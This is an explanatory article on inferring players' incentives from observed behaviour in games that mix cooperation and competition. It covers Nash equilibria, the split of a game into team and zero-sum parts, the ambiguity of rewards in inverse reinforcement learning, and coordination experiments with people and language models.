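# Inferring incentives from behaviour in games that mix cooperation and competition

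## What does it mean to infer incentives from behaviour in a game?

Inferring incentives from behaviour means working out what agents are trying to achieve from what they do. The agents may be people, firms or machines, and their goals often agree in part and conflict in part. For example, two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment compete for right of way, but they also cooperate because neither wants a crash. A recording of the junction contains only their positions and speeds, so an observer has to infer from these how much each driver minds waiting and whether either cares about the other's delay.

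In a simulator, the designer can write the incentives down. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) simulates four cars at a four-way junction and gives each a reward of 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision. The cars compete even though no reward depends on beating another car. Rewards are discounted, so they count for less the later they arrive. Each car therefore does better by crossing sooner, but they cannot all cross at once.

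On a real street, drivers' incentives are not written down and have to be inferred from how they drive. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a game with ten behavioural parameters per vehicle to recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' paths with a mean position error of one metre, but the recordings did not determine how much weight drivers put on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, arguably the most relevant parameter here. They also tested one version of the model in which vehicles cooperate and another in which they act independently. On 96 held-out vehicles, the game's error was 7.42 metres, and the errors of the other two versions were only about a third of a metre larger. This is weak evidence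 that drivers are self-interested and respond to one another.

The undetermined weight matters when conditions change. In simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% of encounters ended in a collision. The researchers eliminated the collisions by stiffening the term that keeps vehicles from touching and by using safety and comfort targets to set two weights that the recordings had left undetermined, the conflict weight and a steering weight.

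### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's actions together. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In symbols, write V_i for player i's expected payoff, π_i for that player's strategy and π_−i for the strategies of all the others. The strategies marked with a star are a Nash equilibrium if

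V_i(π_i\*, π_−i\*) ≥ V_i(π_i, π_−i\*)

for every player i and every alternative strategy π_i. The condition covers only changes that one player makes alone. Two players can therefore sit at an equilibrium that both of them dislike.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either action (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

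Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests coincide. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs always add up to zero. In a common-interest game, or team game, all players receive the same payoff. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the game can have any mixture of conflict and common interest. The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum because its payoffs total 6, 5 or 2, depending on what the players do.

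Drivers at a junction adjust their speed from moment to moment, and each adjustment changes the situation the others face. The usual model for this is a Markov game. Play moves through a sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars. In each state the players act at the same time, each collects a reward, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a player's payoff is the expected total of these discounted rewards. A strategy in a Markov game is usually called a policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by unilaterally switching policy, whatever the starting state.

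### Shared and opposed interests in one game

For two players there is an exact way to separate the common interest in a game from the conflict. Let A be the table of payoffs for one player, who picks the row, and B the table for the other, who picks the column. Then

(A, B) = ((A+B)/2, (A+B)/2) + ((A−B)/2, (B−A)/2).

The first term on the right is a team game, because both players receive the average of their two payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game in which each player receives half the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other's. This is the only way to split the game into a team part T and a zero-sum part Z, because A = T + Z and B = T − Z together imply that T = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, use this decomposition to define a fair settlement between players who can sign contracts.

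For the prisoner's dilemma the split comes out as follows, with the row player's entry first.

| Row player, column player | Payoffs | Team part, for each | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The zero-sum part is non-zero only where the players act differently. Taken alone, the team part makes cooperation the better action whatever the other player does, and the zero-sum part makes defection the better one. The dilemma is the sum of the two parts, and in it the zero-sum part outweighs the team part, so defection is always better. Against a cooperator, switching to defection loses 0.5 in the team part and gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part, for a net gain of 2. Against a defector, it loses 1.5 and gains 2.5, for a net gain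 of 1.

The split assumes that the two players' payoffs are in the same units. Kalai and Kalai assume that players value outcomes in money and can pay one another. In their example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 a customer, the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, and there they earn $400 between them. They would earn $680 between them if the second vendor went to the airport instead. This choice gives the highest team part, $340 each. The zero-sum part is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the settlement is $440 for the first and $240 for the second. To reach it, the first vendor pays the second $160 of the $600 earned at the beach.

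Without money or some other common scale, the split into team and zero-sum parts is arbitrary. For example, doubling all of the column player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma leaves every best response and the equilibrium unchanged. But the payoffs for mutual cooperation change from 3 each to 3 and 6, which split into a team part of 4.5 each and a zero-sum part of −1.5 and 1.5, so a cell that had no conflict now has one. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell the two versions apart. Any statement about how competitive a pair of players really is therefore depends on an assumption about units that does not come from their behaviour.

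### Why one agent's reward is already ambiguous

Inferring a single agent's incentives from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions of an agent presumed to act well by its own standards, and searches for the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller. In an early machine learning treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set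 is large.

The rewards consistent with an agent's behaviour always include the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when no outcome is better than any other. Ruling out constant rewards does not help much. As Cao and colleagues point out, one can also give the agent any positive amount for the action it took in each state and nothing for the alternatives. This amounts to supposing that the agent likes doing what it does, and it cannot be used to predict what the agent would do somewhere new. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. This is a sensible way to break ties, but the selected reward need not be the agent's actual one.

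A subtler ambiguity survives even when the reward looks perfectly reasonable. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), a potential, to every state s, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, without changing which policy is best. The reason is that the additions cancel along any path. What the agent gains on entering a state it pays back, after discounting, on leaving it, and the total depends only on where the path began. Every policy's score from a given starting point shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays put.

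Suppose a car passes from the approach road into the junction and then out of it, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The junction has a potential of 10, and the other two places have a potential of zero. Entering the junction then adds 9 to the car's reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two cancel. A car that stays longer loses 1 for each extra step, and the discounted sum is still zero. The best way to drive is therefore unchanged, but anyone who read the altered reward literally would conclude that the driver likes entering junctions and dislikes leaving them.

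Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: beyond this kind of shaping and multiplication by a positive number, no change to the reward is safe in every environment. In one particular environment many more may be. Noise in the agent's behaviour helps somewhat, since the frequency of a mistake then carries information about its cost, but Cao and colleagues give a simple count of what remains. With n states and k actions a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The agent's choice probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because they must add up to one in each state. That leaves n numbers free, one per state, and they play the part of the potential. The same limit appears as a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), where rewards over states and actions are identified only up to shaping, however rich the data. ("Identified" means that only one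 value is consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions.)

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. To imitate a driver at the same junction, any reward that fits the data and singles out the driver's own policy will do. That reward may still give the wrong answer about how the driver would behave if the road layout changed, or about what the driver cares about.

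### What other agents add

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based reward shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even when each player has a different potential. Each player's reward is therefore subject to at least the same ambiguities as a single agent's.

The observer now also needs a solution concept, the rule assumed to link rewards to behaviour. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, write each player's payoff as a weighted sum of known features, such as risk or comfort, and look for weights under which the recorded joint actions form a particular type of equilibrium. The modeller normally chooses the type. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, note that driving studies generally fix the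 structure of the game in advance and use recordings to tune it. They measured timing in six driving datasets and found no single structure. In one dataset, both drivers changed speed at practically the same time in 44% of encounters between vehicles on conflicting paths, as in a game of simultaneous moves, and one after the other in 49%.

Even if the observer is right to assume a Nash equilibrium, one equilibrium can fit many different rewards. Some may make the players rivals and others may not, an ambiguity that does not arise with a single agent. Suppose the observer sees only mutual defection. The equilibrium condition requires that neither player would have earned more by cooperating alone. That gives two inequalities for a game with eight payoffs, and neither inequality includes what the players would have earned by cooperating together. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's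 dilemma, of its zero-sum part taken alone, and of a team game that pays both players 1 when both defect and 0 otherwise. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that rewards which fit an observed equilibrium can even turn a coordination game into a different kind of game, with equilibria that the original did not have.

Conversely, one set of rewards can have several equilibria. For a lone agent, all optimal policies are equally good, and in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, but in a general-sum game a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Suppose two cars meet at the junction with the simulator's rewards, 2 for arriving and −4 for a crash, and waiting a turn multiplies the value of arriving by 0.9. If one goes and the other waits, they earn 2 and 1.8. If both go, each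 loses 4, and if both wait, neither can earn more than 1.8. Each driver does best by going if the other waits and waiting if the other goes, so the first driver has priority in one equilibrium and the second has it in another. A recording in which the same driver always yields therefore fits two drivers with identical incentives who have settled into one of these equilibria as well as it fits a bold driver and a timid one.

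## Why do mixed motives often leave a game with several equilibria?

The two cars at the junction had two equilibria because each driver's best action depended on what the other did. Each player's best action also depends on the other's in two textbook games, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, which are small enough to find all their equilibria by hand.

### Two games worked by hand

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, so a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

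| Row player, column player | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a pure equilibrium nobody randomises, so only the four cells need checking. A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting the stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hares, so both of these cells are equilibria. The other two are not, because in each the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching alone and the hare hunter would gain 1.

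There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the hunters randomise. A player will randomise only when both actions have the same expected payoff. If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from choosing the stag and 3 from choosing the hare, so the two are equal at p = 3/4. The hunters are therefore in equilibrium if each chooses the stag with probability 3/4. Each then expects a payoff of 3, which choosing the hare would guarantee. This equilibrium is fragile, because a hunter who thinks the other's probability of choosing the stag is even slightly above 3/4 should always choose the stag, and one who thinks it is slightly below should always choose the hare.

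In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

| Row player, column player | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Football | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at the opera is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the football, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Going to different places is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by joining the other. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the column player goes to the opera. The row player's expected payoff is 3q from the opera and 2(1 − q) from the football, so the row player is indifferent when q = 2/5. By the same reasoning, the column player is indifferent when the row player goes to the opera with probability 3/5. The two meet with probability 12/25, and each has an expected payoff of 3 × 2/5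 = 1.2. Both would do better in either pure equilibrium, where the lower payoff is 2.

Which equilibrium players reach can depend on how they adjust to each other. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired simulated agents in a version of this game with the same mixed equilibrium. One type of agent stuck to its preferred event and ended up in its preferred equilibrium against every agent that learned from its rewards. But when two agents of this type played each other, they always went to different events and earned nothing.

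### Where the extra equilibria come from

Mixed motives are neither necessary nor sufficient for several equilibria, though these games may suggest that they produce them. The prisoner's dilemma mixes motives but has only one equilibrium. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes drivers who meet head-on and get 1 each if they keep to the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. The drivers have no conflict, yet their game has two pure equilibria. With ten options to match on, it would have ten.

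Splitting each game into its team and zero-sum parts, as for the prisoner's dilemma earlier, shows what each part contributes. The table lists the pure equilibria, with the row player's action first.

| Game | Team part alone | Zero-sum part alone | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | Both stag; both hare | Both hare | Both stag; both hare |
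| Battle of the sexes | Both opera; both football | Opera, football | Both opera; both football |

In the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, the team part already has several equilibria, and the zero-sum part changes what they are like. In the stag hunt, the zero-sum part adds 1.5 to the advantage of choosing the hare, whatever the other hunter does. The stag is the better choice in the team part alone when the other hunter is more than 3/8 likely to choose it, but in the whole game that threshold rises to 3/4. In the battle of the sexes, both meeting places are worth 2.5 to each player in the team part, so neither minds where they meet. The zero-sum part makes each player prefer a different place.

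A game can have several equilibria only if at least one player's best action depends on what others do. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium because defecting is best for each player whatever the other does. But this dependence does not guarantee several equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each player's best action depends on the other's, but whichever sides they show, the loser would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. Several pure equilibria appear when the players' choices reinforce each other in more than one combination, with each player's choice making the other's the best response.

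### The contrast with zero-sum games

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria as well, but for two players it hardly matters which one they play. Let V(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses strategy x and the column player uses y. The column player's payoff is −V(x, y). Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

V(x, y) ≥ V(x′, y) ≥ V(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because the row player cannot gain by leaving x while the column player uses y. The second holds because the column player, who wants V to be low, cannot lower it by leaving y′ while the row player uses x′. Exchanging the two equilibria in this argument gives

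V(x′, y′) ≥ V(x, y′) ≥ V(x, y).

Together, the two chains imply that all four values are equal, so the strategies are interchangeable. Since x′ does as well as x against y, and y does as well as y′ against x′, (x′, y) is also an equilibrium. Each player can therefore pick any equilibrium strategy without needing to know which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

In the battle of the sexes, the two pure equilibria give each player different payoffs, and their strategies are not interchangeable. The row player gets 3 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. If the row player goes to the opera, as in one equilibrium, and the column player goes to the football, as in the other, both get nothing.

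### What selects an equilibrium

Game theorists have tried to narrow the set of equilibria by adding requirements to Nash equilibrium. As Crawford explains, most of these requirements are only that following an equilibrium is in each player's interest once everyone expects it. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt meet this condition easily.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in 1988 for selecting between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium whose action is better for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare 3, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. When the criteria favour different equilibria, Harsanyi and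 Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance. Neither criterion selects between the opera and football equilibria, because the players' positions mirror each other.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) tested both criteria. It measured the safety of choosing the stag by the stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner choosing the hare at which the stag is still a best response. The stag is risk-dominant when this exceeds 1/2, and here it is 1/4. In the main experiment, 70 students played 16 stag hunts in parallel for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. By the last round, 97% chose the stag in the game with the largest basin (0.765) and 9% in the game with the smallest (0.091). The criteria predicted choices less reliably in the games between these extremes. In one game where the stag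 was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, only 40% chose it.

### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known coordination experiment is a stag hunt with more players and more actions. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose effort levels from 1 to 7 without communicating. As Crawford reports the design, each student earned, per round,

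$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort),

and learned only the group's lowest effort afterwards. If everyone chooses the same effort, raising one's own costs 10 cents and achieves nothing, while lowering it by one saves 10 cents and loses 20. Every common effort level is therefore an equilibrium, and there are seven of them. Everybody prefers the top one, which pays $1.30 each, to the bottom one, which pays $0.70.

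The large groups nevertheless moved towards the lowest effort. First-round choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached the lowest level. They had understood the game well enough, since 96% were choosing the highest effort, 7, by the fifth round when the experimenters made effort free. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds. By contrast, 90% of students who played in fixed pairs with the same payoff table reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

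The payoffs show why group size matters so much. Suppose that everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 pays a sure $0.70, so 7 is worth choosing only if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half. A single partner would need to choose 7 at least half the time, whereas 14 others choosing independently would each need to choose it about 95% of the time. Fixed pairs had a further advantage because a player could choose high efforts early on to encourage the partner to do the same later.

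Results of later experiments with this kind of game varied by place. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran it in Copenhagen and found that even groups of six frequently reached the best equilibrium, in sharp contrast to experiments of the same design in other countries. The larger the share of Danes in a group, the higher its minimum effort. But in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, another Copenhagen experiment, only 7 of 78 groups of four reached the best equilibrium. Effort cost more relative to its benefit in that experiment, which makes the high-effort equilibria riskier. Playing 50 rounds instead of 10 made no noticeable difference, nor did raising the stakes fivefold.

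### Precedent and convention

Players who have already met can also coordinate on whatever happened last time. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) rewarded players for staying close to their group's median effort and for a high median. Again there were seven pure equilibria, one for each effort level. Almost every group converged on its first-round median, so groups with the same payoff table settled on different efforts and earned different amounts.

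The first median may not have been an accident. Al-Ubaydli (2011), in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, suspected that cautious people both start at the safe equilibrium and stay there. To separate caution from history, he grouped three people with four computer players. The computers all made the same randomly selected choice, which fixed the median for two rounds, and the people then played a third round on their own. All nine groups with a good precedent kept to the better equilibrium, but only three of the ten with a bad precedent stayed at the worse one, so the precedent changed the outcome by 30 percentage points. When groups contained only people and precedents arose naturally, every group repeated its earlier median, and the apparent effect was 100 points. These small samples suggest that much of the persistence came from the people rather than from history. People who chose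 the safe action in the first round were also more risk-averse on average in a separate test.

A convention is a precedent that a whole population shares. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created populations of 24 copies of the same language model. In each encounter, two copies picked a name from a list of ten, gained points if the names matched and lost the same number if they did not. Each copy could see only its own last five encounters. With three of the four models, a population agreed on a single name within 15 rounds. The winning name varied from run to run, but some names won more often than others, even with models whose copies had shown no preference at the start. An observer would therefore be wrong to infer from the winning name that the agents had wanted it all along.

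Populations do not always reach full agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), language-model agents interacted over networks. After about 200 rounds, the typical run had narrowed to three names or fewer, but only a minority of runs had settled on one. Agents with the same incentives can therefore follow different conventions within one population.

### Same rewards, different behaviour

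Two groups with identical rewards can therefore behave quite differently, so a difference in behaviour does not prove a difference in incentives. For example, Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled data from earlier stag hunt experiments, and eight of the sessions used the game worked out above, up to a change of units. By the eighth round, everybody was choosing the stag in at least one of those sessions, and nobody was in at least one other. The sessions came from three experiments, and differences in procedure might explain some of the gap. But the new experiment used the same procedure throughout, and in one of its games the share choosing the stag still rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

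One objection is that such groups may have different incentives after all, if only because people with different attitudes to risk value the same sums of money differently. Al-Ubaydli's results point this way, and *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that in a model of large populations, sufficiently risk-averse learners end up at the safe equilibrium and sufficiently risk-seeking ones at the higher-payoff one. Dal Bó and colleagues tested the idea by paying some students in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to make everyone risk-neutral. These students behaved much like the others, so risk attitudes probably explain little of the variation in that experiment. Expectations are a more likely cause. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) found that groups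 whose members felt closer to one another reached better equilibria in minimum-effort games, and they traced this mainly to beliefs about what the others would do rather than to concern for them.

Differences in behaviour are better evidence of different incentives when a game has only one equilibrium. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. In the last round, defection earns more points whatever the other player does, so neither expectations about the other player nor a choice between equilibria can justify cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Either the two models differ in how much they value something besides points, or one of them does not apply the reasoning that makes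 defection the best choice.

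## Which different rewards fit the same demonstrations?

Players with very different rewards can behave in exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only their behaviour is left with a set of candidate rewards. This set, called the feasible reward set, contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium.

### Two inequalities for eight payoffs

Suppose that two hunters both go for the stag, and that the observer takes this to be a Nash equilibrium. Write R₁(Hare, Stag) for the first hunter's payoff when the first chooses the hare and the second chooses the stag, and so on. The equilibrium condition is then

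R₁(Stag, Stag) ≥ R₁(Hare, Stag) and R₂(Stag, Stag) ≥ R₂(Stag, Hare).

As with mutual defection earlier, these two inequalities are the only limits on the eight payoffs. A hunter's payoffs when the partner chooses the hare can take any value.

If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each inequality holds half the time, so a quarter of all two-by-two games fit the observation. In three quarters of the games that fit, at least one hunter prefers the stag whatever the other does, and hunting the stag together is the only equilibrium. In the remaining quarter, hunting hares is also an equilibrium, as it is in the stag hunt.

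Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit the same demonstrations. In the first, hunting the stag is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other hunter does.

| Row player, column player | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the partner chooses the stag, a hunter earns 2 by choosing the stag and 0 by choosing the hare. If the partner chooses the hare, the hunter earns 0 by choosing the stag and −1 by choosing the hare. Both hunters choosing the hare is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The hunters also receive the same payoff as each other in every outcome, so this is a team game.

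The second example has equilibria that the stag hunt lacks.

| Row player, column player | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Hunting the stag together is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone still gets 2. The two outcomes in which the hunters choose differently are now equilibria too. The hunter who chose the hare gets 2 and would also get 2 after switching, while the one who chose the stag gets −1 and would get −10 after switching. In these outcomes, each hunter would rather be the one who chose the hare, so the game resembles a contest over who gives way.

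These new equilibria depend on ties. If a hunter strictly preferred the stag whenever the partner chose it, nobody would choose the hare against a stag hunter in equilibrium. Defining the feasible set with > instead of ≥ would therefore exclude the second table. This would not help much in practice, because raising the payoff for hunting the stag together from 2 to 2.01 removes the new equilibria, but a player who still followed one of them would lose only 0.01.

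The demonstrations also fit a purely competitive game in which both hunters get 0 when they choose the same animal, and otherwise the stag hunter wins 1 from the hare hunter. Hunting the stag is again dominant, and the payoffs always add up to zero. Constant payoffs fit any behaviour, as they do for a single agent, and *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) uses them to show why an observer has to restrict the set of possible rewards.

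### What goes wrong when a feasible reward is put to use

A reward fitted to one equilibrium may have other equilibria that are bad for the players under their true rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi measure this by the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain in the true game by changing only their own policy. They prove that for any method that selects a non-constant reward from the feasible set of one equilibrium, there is a Markov game in which players trained on that reward can end up with a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ). This is the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor, because discounting by γ limits the total reward a player can collect. The gap is comparable to ten steps' worth of reward at γ = 0.9 and a hundred steps' worth at γ = 0.99.

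Their construction is a stag hunt in which the players' first joint action sends them to one of three further states. Later actions make no difference there, so the players cannot undo a poor first choice. In simulations of this game, rewards recovered from one equilibrium produced new equilibria from which players could gain by deviating in the true game.

One remedy is to accept only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, hunting hares together must then also be an equilibrium, which rules out both tables above. But an observer who has seen one equilibrium does not know the others, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general-sum Markov games. They therefore consider players who choose with some noise.

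### The feasible set in a Markov game

In a Markov game an action also affects future states, so the equilibrium condition involves rewards and transition probabilities together. Take a pure equilibrium, and let a\*_−i be the actions that the players other than i choose in state s. A reward for player i is feasible if there is a number V_i(s) for each state and a number A_i(s, a_i) ≥ 0 for each state and action such that

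R_i(s, a_i, a\*_−i) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_i, a\*_−i) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a_i),

with A_i equal to zero for the action that player i takes in equilibrium. Here P gives the probability of each next state s′.

V_i(s) is the player's total discounted payoff from state s onwards. The two terms with V_i give the reward that would make an action exactly as good as the equilibrium one, and A_i is what the player loses by choosing that action instead. Each choice of V_i and non-negative A_i yields a different feasible reward. Varying V_i is potential-based shaping, which already makes a single agent's reward ambiguous. In a one-shot game, γ is zero, V_i is the equilibrium payoff, and the formula reduces to the inequalities for the two hunters.

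The formula applies only where the other players keep to their equilibrium actions. Where any of them does something else, player i's reward is unrestricted, and this is where most of the rewards are. If four cars at a junction can each speed up, hold their speed or brake, there are 81 joint actions in each state. For each car, the equilibrium restricts 3 of the 81 rewards and leaves 78 free. (The formula follows Freihaut and Ramponi, with two corrections. Their printed version omits the condition A_i ≥ 0 and also restricts rewards where other players deviate, although their stag hunt example leaves those free.)

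A mixed equilibrium is more informative than a pure one, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions used. If the observer knows that each hunter chooses the stag with probability 3/4, the first hunter's payoffs must satisfy

¾R₁(Stag, Stag) + ¼R₁(Stag, Hare) = ¾R₁(Hare, Stag) + ¼R₁(Hare, Hare),

and the second hunter's must satisfy a matching equation. This still leaves six of the eight payoffs free.

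### What one-shot play cannot reveal

Even if an observer could see how each player responds to every possible strategy of the other, and not just how they play in one equilibrium, the observer still could not work out the whole reward.

Take the prisoner's dilemma, and add 5 to a player's payoff whenever the other player defects.

| Row player, column player | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
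|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |

In both games, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of each. But the second game is a pure team game, in which mutual defection is the best outcome for both players. Its zero-sum part is zero, whereas the zero-sum part of the original game outweighed the team part. An observer therefore can't identify the shares of cooperation and competition, even if they know every best response and measure both players' payoffs in the same units.

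The added 5 has no effect on choices because the player who receives it cannot influence it. The general term for such a payoff is the nonstrategic component, the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. In symbols, it is a function h_i with

h_i(a_i, a_−i) = h_i(a_i′, a_−i)

for any two actions a_i and a_i′ of player i. Two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only by a nonstrategic component, a definition used by Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*. Every difference between a player's actions is the same in both games, whatever the player believes about the others. Noisy players whose choice probabilities depend on these differences behave identically in both games as well.

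In a two-by-two game, each player's nonstrategic component consists of two numbers, one for each action of the other player, so four of the eight numbers needed to specify the payoffs cannot be inferred from best responses. The other four can be written as each player's gains from choosing stag over hare, one for when the partner chooses stag and one for when the partner chooses hare. In the stag hunt worked out earlier, these gains are 1 and −3. Best responses depend only on the ratio of the two gains, which sets the threshold of 3/4. An observer who knew every best response of both hunters would therefore know only two of the eight numbers, one ratio for each hunter. In the prisoner's dilemma, best responses do not reveal even the ratio, because a player who always defects has no threshold.

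The missing numbers determine whether the players help or harm each other, and so which outcomes are good for them. Suppose each hunter in that stag hunt gets an extra 2 whenever the other chooses the hare. The stag equilibrium still gives each hunter 4, but the hare equilibrium now gives each of them 5 instead of 3. The hare equilibrium is now payoff-dominant instead of the stag equilibrium, although no best response has changed. The hare equilibrium is also still risk-dominant, because risk dominance depends only on the two gains.

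If people tend to choose the equilibrium that pays everyone more, the extra 2 would make them hunt hares more often, and an observer could infer it from their behaviour. But the observer would need to know how the players select equilibria, and payoff dominance predicted this only roughly in the experiments described earlier. This approach also would not help with the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

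Another response is to assume that the nonstrategic component is zero. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call a game normalised if each player's payoffs add up to zero across that player's own actions, whatever the others do. Any game can be normalised by subtracting the average of those payoffs. This is convenient, but it can change which outcomes appear better for the players. Normalising the prisoner's dilemma gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection, so an observer who normalises by default would wrongly conclude that the prisoners are better off when both defect than when both cooperate.

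### Which games fit a team, and which fit rivals

Adding nonstrategic payoffs can turn some games, but not all, into team games. Those that can be converted this way are called potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. The team game's common payoff is called the potential. When one player alone switches action, that player's gain equals the change in the potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the potential is 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects and 6 when both do.

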